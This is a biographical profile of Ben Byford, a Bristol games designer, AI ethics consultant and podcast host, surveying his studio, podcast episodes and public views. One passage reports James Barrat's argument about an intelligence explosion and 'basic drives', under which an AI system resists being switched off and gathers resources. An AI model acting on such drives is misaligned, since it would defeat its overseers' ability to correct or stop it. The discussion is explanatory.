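# Ben Byford: designer, AI ethics consultant and podcast host

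## From freelance web design to games development

Ben Byford is a games designer, web developer and AI ethics consultant who works in Bristol, England. Since 2016 he has made The Machine Ethics Podcast, a series of interviews about artificial intelligence and society. He runs a small studio, Nuclear Candy Games, and is a director of Bristol Games Hub, a non-profit group for the city's game developers. He also teaches data science, design and coding, and consults under the name Ethical by Design.

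Byford was still making the Machine Ethics Podcast in December 2026, when episode 119 came out. The best recent evidence for the studio and the directorship is Develop Conference's *Ben Byford*, a speaker profile for a session on the ethics of using AI in games, which mentions both. Byford lists Develop, a games industry event, among his engagements for July 2026, the latest date for which there is evidence of either post. Much of the rest of the record comes from Byford himself, through his own site and the kind of profiles that speakers usually write for organisers. These sources are good evidence of what he did and for whom, but weaker evidence of how well it went.

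People use the following terms loosely. *AI ethics* is the study and practice of deciding how people should build and use AI, and who is responsible for its effects. *Responsible AI* is the usual business term for policies and practices meant to keep an organisation's AI fair, safe and accountable. *Machine ethics*, in the narrow sense, is the attempt to build machines that make moral decisions themselves.

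Suppose a games studio wants software to generate its characters' speech during play. Whether the studio owes anything to the actors whose recordings trained the software is a question of AI ethics. A company rule about which tools staff may use and who approves the results falls under responsible AI. A researcher in machine ethics would ask whether the software itself could judge that a line is cruel and withhold it for that reason.

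Byford's Machine Ethics Podcast covers much more than machine ethics. He says it grew into a place to discuss the ethics of technology generally, with AI still at the core. Episode 108, with Jen Semler in February 2026, kept to the narrower subject and discussed what makes something a moral agent and how one might create one. The December episode covered AI jargon and responsible AI policies, among other things.

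### Web design

Byford worked mainly as a freelance web designer from 2009 to 2018, according to SOUR's *Machine Learning Ethics* (2025), the notes to a podcast interview with him. His large jobs were for companies like Virgin.com, the website of Richard Branson's Virgin group. He also did medium-sized projects for the BFI (British Film Institute) and Virgin Unite, the group's charitable foundation, and made many sites for small businesses, start-ups and creative people.

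Much of this was mediation. Byford often stood between a development team and its client, according to SOUR, and he prides himself on cutting through jargon so that technical people and everybody else can work together. If a client asks for a page that feels friendlier, for example, somebody has to translate that into specific changes for the developers and explain the cost to the client. The December 2026 episode of his podcast, on helping people past the language of AI, suggests that the interest has lasted.

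Byford's site lists 21 clients, without dates or descriptions of the work. They include Aardman Animations (the Bristol studio behind Wallace and Gromit), the food delivery company Just Eat and the advertising agency VCCP, but not the BFI. The list is best read as a record of whom he has worked with in any capacity, not only as a web designer. It also includes Cambridge Spark, Decoded and Ada College, where he has taught; his own company, Nuclear Candy Games; and Bristol Games Hub, which he helps to direct.

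Byford did not switch completely from web design to games in 2018. In January 2022, AIhub's *The Machine Ethics podcast deepdive AI and games* (2022) described him as a freelance games designer, an AI ethics consultant and a teacher of code, design and data science. SOUR still introduced him as a freelance web designer in May 2025, but a few lines later it gave his main focus as computer games, along with discussing and writing about AI ethics. He seems to have added games to his web work and later shifted more of his time to them.

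### Eulergy

Byford also tried to start a company with a social purpose. Eulergy was a matchmaking site for research, and Slawson interviewed him about it for *Good Business*, a column in the magazine Positive News. Students and academics posted information about their research projects, and the site matched them to organisations that could offer collaboration, funding, data, resources or experience. Organisations could also post requests for research and find academics already interested in that area. At the time of the undated interview, anyone could register, and the service was free during its public beta test. Byford promised academics that their accounts would always be free, which suggests that he expected businesses to pay eventually.

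Part of his motivation was dissatisfaction with universities, where he saw too little support for research in a sector preoccupied with online courses, higher student fees and enterprise. He also wanted small and medium-sized organisations to have easier access to graduates, intellectual property and new ideas. "Where else do you find people whose job it is to think?" he asked.

The interview gives little evidence of whether Eulergy worked. When Slawson asked for an example of a successful match, Byford described an interior design company with a project on art and wellbeing in hospitals. The company was still looking for art and psychology students to work on a real scheme for a London hospital. He hoped that within five years Eulergy would be helping thousands of students and companies collaborate every year. By 2025, SOUR was listing it among his earlier ventures and calling him a co-founder,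 whereas Slawson called him the founder.

Byford had previously fallen out with people over business ethics, and in the conversation he advised other founders to talk openly about what their company is for. He thought there would be trouble if all but one of a small team believed the aim was mainly to make money when the company was more concerned with social impact.

### Bristol Games Hub and Co-op Mode

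Much of Byford's games career has involved Bristol Games Hub, a non-profit run by and for people in games. Debbie and Tomas Rawlings, of Auroch Digital and Game The News, set it up in early 2013 with Ben Trewhella, the director of Opposable Games. It began by offering cheap desks. According to TechSPARK, which reports on the region's technology companies, a desk in the early days cost £110 a month, bills included, on a rolling contract. The building, on Stokes Croft, then housed 14 companies. The Hub ran game jams, in which people build a game within a time limit, sessions where developers analysed a topic such as narrative, and socials called Antisocials.

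Co-op Mode came later in the same building. According to Bristol Games Hub's *New workspace survey*, the Hub "and subsequently Co-op Mode" ran a workspace and incubator for games there between 2013 and 2023, but the survey doesn't give the date of the changeover. Byford ran Co-op Mode, according to both SOUR and his own site, though no source gives the year he started. *About CO-OP MODE*, a listing on the workspace hire site Zipcube, describes a not-for-profit for game developers, web designers and people working in immersive technology such as virtual reality. This mix of trades was close to Byford's own.

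A fixed desk at Co-op Mode cost £200 a month. Members could use two meeting rooms, one with a green screen for videos, and attend regular events where developers showed their latest projects and web designers swapped techniques. The space closed on 1 May 2023. Bristol Games Hub attributes the closure partly to Covid and partly to companies outgrowing the building.

Byford became a director of the Hub almost a year later, on 26 April 2024, according to Companies House's *Bristol Games Hub Ltd*. The old workspace had closed by then, and the Hub's public activity centres on events. On the last Thursday of each month it still holds its Antisocial, an evening of talks, demonstrations and playtesting followed by beer. It was also a partner in the expo at IMPACT! Indie Games 2026, a day of talks and playable games from Bristol and the south-west. Sometime after the closure, the Hub surveyed local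 developers to gauge interest in buying and fitting out a new building, hoping to take a business case to funders. A director's job there could be rather different if the Hub found the money.

### Nuclear Candy Games

Byford's studio, Nuclear Candy Games, also came out of the Hub. Its members met there and, according to the studio, formed the company to fulfil a publishing contract, under which a publisher backs or sells a game that somebody else makes. Byford says he co-founded it with friends. The earliest project the studio lists began in 2023.

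The team has five people. Byford leads design and also works on development. Marc Griffiths writes code and builds prototypes, Thomas McMullan is the writer, Tom Waterhouse draws the illustrations, interfaces and concept art, and Jack Fletcher handles music and sound. Develop Conference says Byford runs the company, while Bristol Creative Industries' membership directory entry *Nuclear Candy Games* names him and Griffiths as the company's key people.

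The studio mostly sells work on other people's games. Clients can hire it to join an existing team, known as co-development, or to make artwork and 3D models. It also builds prototypes and ports games to other machines. It specialises in web games and Unity, a widely used software package for building games.

From 2024 the studio did client work on Star Trucker, a game by Monster And Monster about hauling cargo through space. It implemented features, fixed bugs and helped with porting. The game is now on sale. In 2025 the studio began work on Lakelings for another client, Derailed Arts. Its role there seems larger, covering the prototype, artwork and project management. Lakelings is still in production.

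A Wizard's Wool, the studio's first game of its own, better reflects what Byford and his colleagues want to make. The player is Windle, a wizard who has made a grave mistake, lost the favour of the King and ended up as a disgraced shepherd. With his dog Patches, he has to rescue his sheep, fight enemies known as the Frayed and rebuild the kingdom. The world looks like woollen craftwork, and there is a light form of "couch co-op", in which two people play together in the same room. The studio calls it a puzzle adventure, while Steam, the online shop that will sell it for Windows and Mac, lists it as an action adventure. It fits the taste the team described to Bristol Creative Industries, for fun games "that are not trying to be films or anything else".

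The game was also unfinished at last report. Work began in 2023, and its Steam page lists the release date as not yet known. Slow progress is common when a small team has to fit its own game around paid client work, but players and critics do not yet have a finished game of the studio's own to judge.

### Mandrake, Impress and smaller projects

Byford designed and built the website for a game called Mandrake using ProcessWire, a content management system that lets people update a site without rewriting its code. His own site also runs on ProcessWire. For a game jam in 2024, he made his first game for the Playdate, a small handheld console with a crank on the side. He has also written recommendations for games companies that want to cut their carbon emissions.

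The job most relevant to his AI work is for Impress, a marketing service for independent game developers, few of whom have a publicity department. Its founder, a developer, built tools to promote games and found that other people wanted them. Impress now helps customers make press kits, find video-makers and streamers who might cover a game, and send them codes that unlock a copy. Another tool, Coverage Bot, collects mentions of a game from the press, YouTube, Twitch, Reddit, podcasts and TikTok.

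Byford describes his part as training machine learning models and working on data pipelines. Training a model means running a program over many examples until the model can make useful predictions about new ones. A data pipeline is the software that gathers those examples, cleans them and delivers them in a form the model can use, and it often takes more effort than the training. Byford is therefore building the kind of system he interviews people about. Machine learning would suit at least two IMPRESS features well, one that finds creators who have covered similar games and another that predicts how many people who wishlist a game will buy it. Neither Byford nor the company specifies which features, if any, use his models.

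## The Machine Ethics Podcast since 2016

In *Welcome to the Machine Ethics podcast*, a three-minute introduction for new listeners, Byford (2021) traced the series to his interest in AI, big data and automation in 2015. He hoped to understand AI better by interviewing "extremely intelligent people" and to pass on some of what they told him. On the podcast's About page, he describes a bigger aim of encouraging people to build technology, especially decision-making algorithms, that promotes human ideals.

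The biography that accompanies many episodes gives 2015 as the podcast's starting year, but episode 1, *Testing automated cars Nick Reed* (Byford and Reed, 2016), is dated 8 March 2016. Byford probably had the idea in 2015 and released nothing until the following March. His first guest, Nick Reed, ran research at the transport laboratory TRL and was technical lead on GATEway, a government project on driverless vehicles in Greenwich. They talked for 36 minutes, mainly about how the UK was testing such cars, with some AI news and a little on neural networks.

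### How the programme works

Most episodes are a conversation of 40 minutes to an hour between Byford and one guest. He opens by asking what AI is, and also asks what excites and scares guests about a future shaped by AI. He occasionally edits the answers together into a short bonus episode, and by 2026 he had made three on what AI is, two on what scares people and two on what excites them.

The answers differ a good deal. In the third set of definitions, summarised in the Machine Ethics Podcast's *Special edition* listing, Reid Blackman described AI as software that learns by example, Marc Steen thought of it as a set of tools, and Marie Oldfield argued that it doesn't truly exist. The opening question is useful because listeners learn early on which view the guest holds, and a guest who thinks of AI as statistics will probably mean something different by "AI rights" or "AI risk" from one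 who thinks of it as an artificial mind.

The fears in the second "What scares you" episode are mostly about people. Ryan Carrier worried about power concentrating in a few hands, Mark Coeckelbergh about totalitarian uses of AI, and Sarah Brin about governments and companies putting growth ahead of workers' rights.

Byford also reviews each year with a guest. He began in December 2020 with Ben Gilburt, and later guests have been Merve Hickok, Olivia Gambelin, Karin Rudolph (twice) and Lisa Talia Moretti. He records at events too. For the 2017 CogX conference in London, he combined clips of talks with short interviews he recorded there. In 2018 he interviewed people at a four-day AI retreat in Norway, where 21 participants hiked and debated ethics and consciousness, and in 2019 he recorded at ORGcon, the digital rights conference.

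He has made two episodes that he calls DeepDives, each with several experts on one subject. The first, in December 2021, was about games, his own trade. Its guests were Amandine Flachs, whose company makes game AI; Tommy Thompson, who runs the YouTube channel AI and Games; and Richard Bartle, who co-wrote the first virtual world, MUD, in 1978. The second was episode 100, in May 2025, about AI and the environment. Hannah Smith, Boris Gamazaychikov, Will Alpine and Mél Hogan discussed the electricity and water that data centres use, and the use of AI to find fossil fuels. The episode also included practical advice, such as choosing a web host that runs on renewable power.

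Josh Artus, who made a podcast about cities, asked questions alongside Byford in 2017, and Gilburt hosted at least one episode alone.

The Machine Ethics Podcast's own list has 8 episodes for 2016, 8 for 2017, 9 for 2018, 12 for 2019, 13 for 2020 and 15 for 2021. It has 7 for 2022, 11 for 2023, 13 for 2024, 10 for 2025 and 13 for 2026 up to 1 December. The 2021 total includes three compilations and the introduction for new listeners. The longest gap between episodes ran from late February to mid-July 2022.

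Of the first 115 episodes, 50 have transcripts. Only one of those is among the first 34 episodes. It is episode 18, the beginner's guide to machine learning with Greg Edwards, which Byford recommends as the place to start. He transcribed nearly every episode from February 2023 to March 2025, at least some of them by machine. The transcript of *An ethos for the future with Wendell Wallach* came from Deepgram, a speech recognition service.

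### From driverless cars to chatbots

Three of the first six episodes were about driverless cars. After Reed, Byford interviewed McCormick in *Law and autonomous cars with Lucy McCormick* (Byford and McCormick, 2016). McCormick, a barrister who specialises in product liability, was co-writing a textbook on the subject. Matthew Channon then discussed insurance, including strict liability, under which somebody has to pay for damage even if they were not at fault. Driverless cars were a sensible starting point for a new podcast on AI ethics, because they were already being trialled on British roads and anyone could see the difficulty of assigning blame for a crash when nobody was driving. Byford's interest in the subject faded, though. The podcast's *Playlists* page groups five episodes under automated vehicles, the most recent from August 2018.

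By then he had moved on to machine ethics in the narrow sense. In *Machine Ethics with Susan and Michael Anderson* (Byford, Anderson and Anderson, 2017), he interviewed two of the field's founders, a philosopher and a computer scientist. They had co-chaired a symposium on machine ethics in 2005, and in 2010 they presented what their biography calls the first robot whose behaviour is guided by an ethical principle.

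One of their topics was prima facie duties, which hold unless a weightier duty overrides them. Suppose a care robot reminds a patient to take a pill and the patient refuses. The robot has a duty to prevent harm and a duty to respect the patient's choice. If the pill is a vitamin, the robot should accept the refusal, but if missing it could be fatal, the robot should perhaps call a nurse. The hard part is getting a machine to weigh the duties sensibly in cases its designers did not foresee. The Andersons don't want it to copy human behaviour, which they consider too flawed a model. In a journal interview, Anderson, Anderson and colleagues also reject a fixed hierarchy of laws loaded in advance.

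Derek Leben proposed a different method in *How to design a moral algorithm with Derek Leben* (Byford and Leben, 2018). It draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would agree to if they did not know what place in society they would occupy. Byford calls this one of his favourite thought experiments in ethics. Rawls thought people in that position would look after whoever came off worst. A computer can apply this idea using a rule called maximin, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is the least bad.

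A car that is about to crash might be able to swerve left, giving the passenger a 90% chance of survival and a cyclist 10%, or right, giving each of them 40%. Under maximin, the car should swerve right, because the worse-off person then has a 40% chance instead of 10%. One objection is that fewer people survive on average, 0.8 instead of 1. A defender can reply that nobody who might turn out to be the cyclist would agree to swerving left. Byford and Leben also discussed whether a robot should respect a person's consent when that person's life is in danger, which is harder to settle by calculation.

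Two years later Byford presented *Moral Machines with Rebecca Raper* (Byford and Raper, 2020), an interview with a doctoral student working on moral machines, as a return to the podcast's roots. By this time more of his guests worked on ethics inside companies or sold advice to them. Rob McCargow, director of AI at the accountancy firm PwC, was a guest in 2019. Josie Young talked in 2021 about responsible AI at Microsoft and about teams that push back against ethics work, and Ryan Carrier described the new business of auditing AI systems in 2022.

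These people have different problems from the Andersons. For example, they need a company to notice that its hiring software is unfair and to give somebody the authority to stop using it, and neither requires a machine with moral judgement. Blackman, who wrote a book on AI ethics strategy, appeared in July 2022, and one of the topics was machine ethics as a fool's errand. In 2017 the Andersons had discussed the opposite idea, that everything will have to have some ethic.

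*Generative AI*, which produces text, images, sound or code, came up as early as 2019, when Byford discussed OpenAI's GPT-2 with the lawyer Jacob Turner. It became a regular subject after ChatGPT's release. In the review of 2022, he and Gambelin discussed copyright, plagiarism and whether artists should be paid for work used as training data. Guy Gadney, who makes interactive stories, spoke in 2024 about wealth moving away from the cultural industries. Topics in 2025 included companion chatbots and "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want and let AI write it.

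The podcast has also gone back to the older subject. In *Fostering morality with Dr Oliver Bridge*, Byford and Bridge (2025) considered whether people could raise an AI to be good, as they try to raise children. *Moral Agents with Jen Semler* (Byford and Semler, 2026) was again about moral agency. Raper, by now a robotics lecturer, returned for *Safe and Moral AI with Rebecca Raper* (Byford and Raper, 2026), in which she and Byford asked whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are safe at all. Chatbots probably account for some of the revival, since machines that gave moral advice were mostly research projects in 2017 and millions of people now have one on their phones.

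### Audience and money

Byford's site shows a count of plays and downloads for each episode. The counts cover only his own website, not Spotify, Apple or other apps.

| Episode | Subject | Date | Website plays and downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Byford and Reed | Testing driverless cars | March 2016 | 2,164 |
| 5, Byford and McCormick | Driverless cars and the law | July 2016 | 2,885 |
| 15, Byford and colleagues | Machine ethics | October 2017 | 4,014 |
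| 23, Byford and Leben | Moral algorithms | August 2018 | 1,390 |
| 44, Byford and Raper | Moral machines | August 2020 | 632 |
| 104, Byford and Bridge | Fostering morality | October 2025 | 286 |
| 108, Byford and Semler | Moral agents | February 2026 | 277 |
| 112, Byford and Raper | Safe and moral AI | June 2026 | 229 |

The early episodes have had up to ten years to collect plays, and listeners may have moved from the website to apps, so the play counts don't show that the podcast has lost nine-tenths of its audience. The Andersons' episode may also owe some of its lead to its title, which is what somebody new to machine ethics would type into a search engine. Even so, a few hundred plays is a small number, and the Machine Ethics Podcast's figures on Castbox, the only app with figures available, are also small: 335 subscribers and 1,942 total plays at 109 episodes. Outsiders can't estimate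 the total across all platforms without numbers from Apple and Spotify.

Some listeners are the sort of people Byford set out to reach. One reviewer on Apple was considering a PhD related to machine ethics, felt overwhelmed by the reading and was relieved to find the interviews. The host of a podcast from the Sentience Institute, which researches the moral status of animals and AI, told the philosopher David Gunkel that he thought he already knew Gunkel's answer to his first question because he had heard it in Byford's interview.

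AIhub, a site that the Association for the Understanding of Artificial Intelligence publishes, also republishes episodes of the podcast. Its *The Machine Ethics Podcast* page and that page's continuation list almost 50 episodes. The first that AIhub republished was Young's, from March 2021. AIhub has also republished older episodes, such as *How to design a moral algorithm with Derek Leben* (2021), which appeared there three years after the original. It was still republishing episodes in August 2026, when its *Safe and moral AI with Rebecca Raper* (2026) came out two months after Byford's own release.

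Listeners can give money through the crowdfunding site Patreon, and companies can sponsor episodes. Airia, which sells a platform for building AI tools at work, sponsored at least two in early 2026. One was about the existential risks of AI and companies that put profit before responsibility. The episode's page discloses the sponsorship, and there is no sign that Airia influenced the episode. Byford still had a conflict of interest in taking an AI company's money for an episode critical of AI companies, and the podcast's guests often discuss conflicts of this kind.

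### Questioning guests who disagree

*Robot Rights with David Gunkel* (Byford and Gunkel, 2020) gives a good idea of how Byford interviews, because there is a full transcript and the subject divides people sharply. Gunkel compared it to abortion. Byford began as usual by asking what AI is, and also asked what robots are. Gunkel answered that AI is an ideology, a way of thinking about intelligence that assumes people can manufacture it. Byford liked this answer, then asked whether there were any actual objects Gunkel would call robots. Gunkel offered the smartphone, an example he borrowed from the computer scientist Joanna Bryson.

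Next Byford asked why the book was called *Robot Rights* and not *AI Rights*. Gunkel admitted it was partly because the alliteration sounded cool. Byford then wondered at length whether an AI can ever be entirely without a body, lost the thread and cheerfully said so. This is fairly typical of the conversation, in which he thinks aloud and sometimes takes a while to reach his question.

He then asked why anyone should consider robots moral patients, meaning things whose interests others ought to take into account. Gunkel replied that people have repeatedly moved the line between "who" and "what", first for animals and later for the environment, and that he wanted to know why moving it again made people so angry.

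Byford had interviewed Bryson in 2017, for an episode entitled "AI as slaves", and he now named her as someone diametrically opposed to Gunkel's approach. He asked Gunkel whether her opinion was wrong or just part of the conversation. Gunkel said he would not call it wrong, but that it rested on assumptions that fail on closer inspection, including a humanism that puts people at the centre and treats everything else as a resource.

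A tougher interviewer would have pressed Gunkel on this point. Byford had not set out any of Bryson's reasons, so Gunkel did not have to answer them, and Byford did not ask which assumptions fail or how. One could object that a person can reject rights for robots and still care about forests and animals, since these are alive and a robot is not. Instead, Byford raised a point from Gunkel's book, that rights for robots need not be the same as human rights, and asked which rights might suit them. Gunkel gave a useful answer. He explained that the jurist Wesley Hohfeld divided rights into claims, powers, privileges and immunities, and said that the two camps often argue because each assumes that robot rights would include things like the vote. Byford's friendly approach is better for getting a guest to explain a position than for testing whether it is sound.

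The podcast has spent less time on *AI alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, than on rights or responsible AI. *AI alignment with Rohin Shah* (Gilburt and Shah, 2020), hosted by Gilburt, was the first episode devoted to it. Shah was then a doctoral student at Berkeley, known for a weekly alignment newsletter with more than 1,600 subscribers. Engineers often train a system with a reward function, a formula that scores what the system does, and the system learns to get high scores. This causes problems when the formula leaves out something people care about. For instance, a video site that rewards its software for keeping people watching may recommend extreme material. Gilburt and Shah discussed recommendation algorithms and extremism. Shah was looking for ways to tell a system what good behaviour is without writing a reward function.

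Byford took up the subject himself ten months later in *AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles*. Miles, who describes himself as a science communicator, discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to handle the full range of tasks that people can. One way to picture it, raised in the interview, is as a narrow AI whose input is the world. A chess program searches for moves that lead to a win, and an AGI would search in the same way among all the actions open to it. It would not need to be conscious to do this or to cause harm.

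Alignment is a separate problem from machine ethics. A perfectly aligned assistant would do what its user intends, even if the user is a fraudster who wants a convincing letter to send to pensioners. The Andersons would want the machine to recognise the fraud and refuse.

Byford heard the most alarming version of the argument from James Barrat, a documentary maker who has written two books on the dangers of AI. By Byford's account, the two were "trying to stay positive" in *Intelligence explosion with James Barrat* (Byford and Barrat, 2026). An intelligence explosion would begin when AI became good enough at AI research to improve itself. Each improved system would do the research better and faster, until people could no longer follow what it was doing. Byford and Barrat also discussed "basic drives", the idea that a system with almost any goal has reason to stay switched on and gather resources,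 since both make it more likely to succeed.

A month later, Byford and another guest, Dietmar Fischer, discussed the fact that AIs don't want anything. This doesn't refute most of Barrat's argument, since a chess program doesn't want anything either and still protects its queen. A better reply would be that the explosion could stall, for example because experiments take time and chips are scarce however clever the researcher is.

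David Gerard spoke to Byford in October 2026. He writes Pivot to AI, a newsletter about the failings of the AI business, and the notes to another podcast, Stilgherrian's *The 9pm S-Bend of Technology with David Gerard*, describe him as waiting patiently for the bubble to burst. He and Byford discussed who is making the money, what AI services cost and what anyone could do with empty data centres. According to the Machine Ethics Podcast, they also covered "the cult of AI and effective altruism" and AI "doomers". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members prioritise the risks of AI. "Doomer" is a mocking name for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe.

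Byford interviewed Barrat and Gerard seven months apart, so neither had to answer the other. They disagree less than the labels suggest. Both talked with Byford about who profits from AI, and a company that loses money on every customer can still build something dangerous. They do disagree about what the technology will be able to do. If Gerard is right about the bubble, a crash could also slow the research that Barrat fears, at least for some years.

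## Consultancy, teaching and public positions on ethical technology

In July 2018, two years after starting the podcast, Byford announced in the notes to *Evolution and AI with Tim Taylor* (Byford and Taylor, 2018) a consultancy for companies that wanted to adopt responsible AI. He called it Ethical by Design, a name that The Ethics Centre and the designer Cennydd Bowles have also used for unrelated works.

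### Consultancy

Byford says that he and a team help organisations make better decisions about AI, using their experience in design, technology, business, data, sociology and philosophy. No case study of the consultancy's work is public, and no client has published a result, so outsiders can't tell how much business it has had or whether any company changed a product because of its advice.

Byford also worked with Methods, a larger consultancy, which introduced him as its AI ethics consultant around the time of his December 2020 interview on HumAIn, a podcast about AI. A month later, Methods recommended Byford's own podcast to its readers. Byford lists the company as a client, so he may have been a contractor rather than an employee.

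Some of Byford's work is training. He lists an internal workshop on generative AI and ethics in June 2023 for an organisation he calls SJS. He also planned a half-day course for businesses, scheduled for March 2024, with Karin Rudolph, who runs the Bristol consultancy Collective Intelligence. The course was to cover generative AI tools, governance and regulation, and include a practical exercise. It is unclear whether it went ahead.

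The best evidence of the advice he gives is a conversation with Rudolph, *2024 in review with Karin Rudolph and Ben Byford* (Byford and Rudolph, 2024). They discussed "shadow AI", the use of chatbots by employees who don't tell their employer. Rudolph explained that someone who can summarise a report in ten minutes instead of two hours may fear that admitting it will bring more work or cost them their job. Byford suggested a company AI policy that sets out for staff and the public which uses are and aren't acceptable, so that nobody has to hide anything.

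Rudolph pointed out that a company has to know what its staff are already doing to write a useful policy, and that frightened staff won't say. Byford replied that a company with no trust is already in trouble. This is true, but such a company still needs a policy. It could perhaps start by promising that nobody will lose their job for being honest, then write the detailed rules once staff have explained what they are doing.

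### Teaching and talks

Byford has taught data science, design and coding with Cambridge Spark and Decoded, which train people at work, and with Ada College, which specialises in digital skills. He gives no dates or course lists.

He is also available to speak or host events, and his audiences vary widely. Byford lists a talk on AI ethics at a GDST high school in London in March 2025 and one about the games industry at Weston College in February 2026. In the same month he took part in a round table called "Make AI Real" at the consultancy Capgemini. He gave a talk on games, AI and ethics at Disneyland Paris in February 2025, and a private one that June on AI ethics, wellness and safeguarding.

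Byford often chairs discussions at conferences. In April 2023 he hosted a panel with the Data Science Festival. According to AIhub, its subjects included ethics as a competitive advantage and technologies that nobody should deploy. He has also chaired discussions at the AI Ethics, Risks and Safety Conference, which Rudolph organises at the Watershed in Bristol. His 2024 round table there was about explainable AI, meaning systems whose decisions people can understand.

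In May 2025 he returned to chair "Living with AI: the next five years", which he released as *AI Ethics, Risks and Safety Conference 2025* (Byford, Fothergill and Mason, 2025). The panellists, Simon Fothergill and Lucy Mason, predicted good and bad developments and discussed copyright, AI in schools, a coming wave of fraud, and whether countries need their own AI capabilities. Someone also asked whether the public is being experimented on.

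Byford also speaks to games developers, the audience closest to his own trade. In April 2025 he took part in a Bristol Games Hub round table subtitled "Hype, Hope, Help or Hell?". In July 2026 he was due to give a 45-minute session, "The Ethics of using AI in Games", at Develop:Brighton. The organisers said attendees would learn how to use AI in games development, the legal and ethical considerations, and what to do next. Byford has not published his own answers to such questions, including whether a five-person studio like his should use generated artwork when it has an illustrator on the team.

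### Personal data

His HumAIn interview took place during the Covid pandemic, when governments were asking people to take part in contact tracing, which identifies those who have been near an infected person. Byford discussed how freely people hand over their data on trust. He argued that legal compliance is not enough to deserve that trust. The relevant law was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. Under GDPR, an organisation needs a lawful reason to use personal data and has to tell people how it is used. People can ask to see their data and, in many cases, to have it deleted.

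A company can follow these rules and still treat people badly. For instance, it could get a customer's consent to send personalised offers, then send them on the evenings when she tends to overspend. No regulator can foresee every such trick, which is a good reason to want designers who notice the problem themselves. Byford thought education should teach people who make technology to reflect on what they are making. He saw both uses and dangers in face tracking, which can animate a game character from an actor's expressions or follow a protester through a crowd.

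He returned to personal data in *Review of 2023 with Karin Rudolph* (Byford and Rudolph, 2024). The transcript doesn't label the speakers, but context usually shows who is talking. They discussed the idea, which Rudolph associated with the web's inventor Tim Berners-Lee, that people should keep their own data and decide who may use it. Byford loved the idea and had worked on interfaces for start-ups that tried it. He had not seen one succeed, mostly because it is hard to attract enough users to make the system useful. He also thought current AI was a poor fit for the idea because its success depends on very large amounts of data.

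### Chatbots and agents

Byford is often unimpressed by what people do with generative AI, though he is not against the technology itself. One of his main worries is advertising. A search engine gives a page of results and usually marks the paid ones, but a chatbot may give a single answer, and a user can't easily tell if an advertiser paid for it. In December 2024 he said this could already be happening.

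Rudolph expected that chatbots would have to label sponsored answers, as search engines do, and thought competition law would become an issue if they drove small companies out. Labels would help with adverts that an AI company sells openly, but less with another practice Byford described, in which website owners write text for models to absorb and repeat, because nobody pays the AI company for those answers. A tile shop, for example, might publish a page containing the words somebody would type when asking for the best kitchen tiles.

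He was also sceptical about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answering questions. Rudolph brought up a Google demonstration in which software phoned a business to make a booking. Byford thought this was needlessly roundabout, because one computer could send the request to another over the internet without synthesising a voice. He felt the same about Anthropic's "computer use", in which the AI moves a mouse around a screen designed for people, and wanted software that could send requests to the computer directly.

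Rudolph found the same demonstrations incredible and thought they were clumsy because they were early versions. A practical reply to Byford is that many businesses have a phone but no booking system, and many programs can only be used through the screen, so an agent that can use what people use can work almost anywhere. Agents have become much more capable since then and now do a lot of their work through code and typed commands, which is closer to what Byford wanted. He conceded at the time that an assistant that knew all the files on your computer might be extremely useful.

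Byford and Rudolph imagined millions of agents pursuing the same thing. Rudolph gave an example she thought came from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, in which patients' agents all insist on an urgent hospital appointment. Byford suggested that agents might need some machine ethics to determine when they should push. He wondered whether the big AI companies or legislators should be responsible for this. Rudolph added that some people would pay for a better agent, and Byford said that everyone else's would be less pushy. If he is right, a polite agent puts its owner at a disadvantage unless all the others are polite too, which is an argument for legislators setting the rules.

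Byford was gloomier in the following review, *2025 wrap up with Lisa Talia Moretti & Ben Byford* (Byford and Moretti, 2026). He and Moretti, a digital sociologist, discussed "AI slop", the careless machine-made material that was filling social media. Byford couldn't see what it was for. He predicted the end of social media because users would be left with only slop and adverts. Moretti rather hoped he was right. Byford had noted that bad AI videos were popular partly because they were bad, but neither considered that people might like some of the slop.

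Byford gets quite a lot of messages from listeners who think they have found a sentient being in a chatbot. He is "super not convinced", because he understands roughly how the systems work. Companies train them on text that people wrote, then train them further on how well they answer questions, so they naturally sound like a person and are pleasant to talk to. This is a good reason not to treat a chatbot's conversation as proof of sentience, but it doesn't rule sentience out. Byford admitted that there is no agreed test for it, but he wished there were one and clearly expected today's chatbots to fail.

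This matters to him partly because of his safeguarding work. He said it is very hard to tell people in education to use a chatbot but not befriend it, and to remember that it tells them what they want to hear. He seems less worried by companionship itself. In the 2023 review, a speaker who is almost certainly Byford liked the idea of a helper like the one in the Iron Man films. He thought people would inevitably get attached to it, but it would exist to make modern life easier and would not need to encourage them or start a romance.

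### Energy use

In December 2024 Byford said the environment was his "main thing" in AI. He hoped language models would hit a hard plateau, after which companies would compete to reduce their environmental impact. A year later he called spending on data centres a colossal waste of time and energy.

Rudolph sympathised but didn't think a plateau would have that effect. She expected developers to look for other methods rather than give up, and more people to use the models at work even if the models improved only slightly. Her argument is strong because total energy use depends on how much people use AI as well as on the size of each new model. If a model needs half the electricity per answer and people ask it for four times as many answers, total use doubles. Models have kept improving quickly, so anybody who shares Byford's concern has to look for other ways to limit the damage, such as cleaner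 power or conditions on new data centres.

### Regulation

Byford wants stronger enforcement. He said so most clearly in January 2026, when people were using Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to turn ordinary photos into explicit ones. Moretti was especially alarmed that they could do this with pictures of children. Byford explained that this is technically hard to prevent because the same system produces acceptable and unacceptable images, and its developers have to block the unacceptable ones without losing the rest. He doubted that such tools were doing the public more good than harm.

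However, he did not accept the technical difficulty as an excuse. He thought the penalty should be proportionate to the platform's size, and a country could ban Grok while leaving the rest of X available. For 2026 he wanted more fines, legal action and testing. Moretti would have blocked X altogether. She pointed out that Italy had once blocked ChatGPT over data protection, and argued that existing laws were adequate but the authorities were not using them. She also argued that governing AI did not have to conflict with making innovative products.

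Byford added that enforcement needs journalists. He said that he could explain why Grok was technically bad, but a good journalist would find out who had been affected and whether it had happened before, which would begin to make a case.

Two years earlier he had identified a limit to fines. Companies obey the EU's AI Act because they want to sell in Europe and avoid large penalties. Individuals who use AI tools for their own purposes have no such incentive and may not realise there is a law. Grok is an example, since individuals were making the images. Fining X would still help, because one company can remove a feature far more easily than the police can find everybody who used it.

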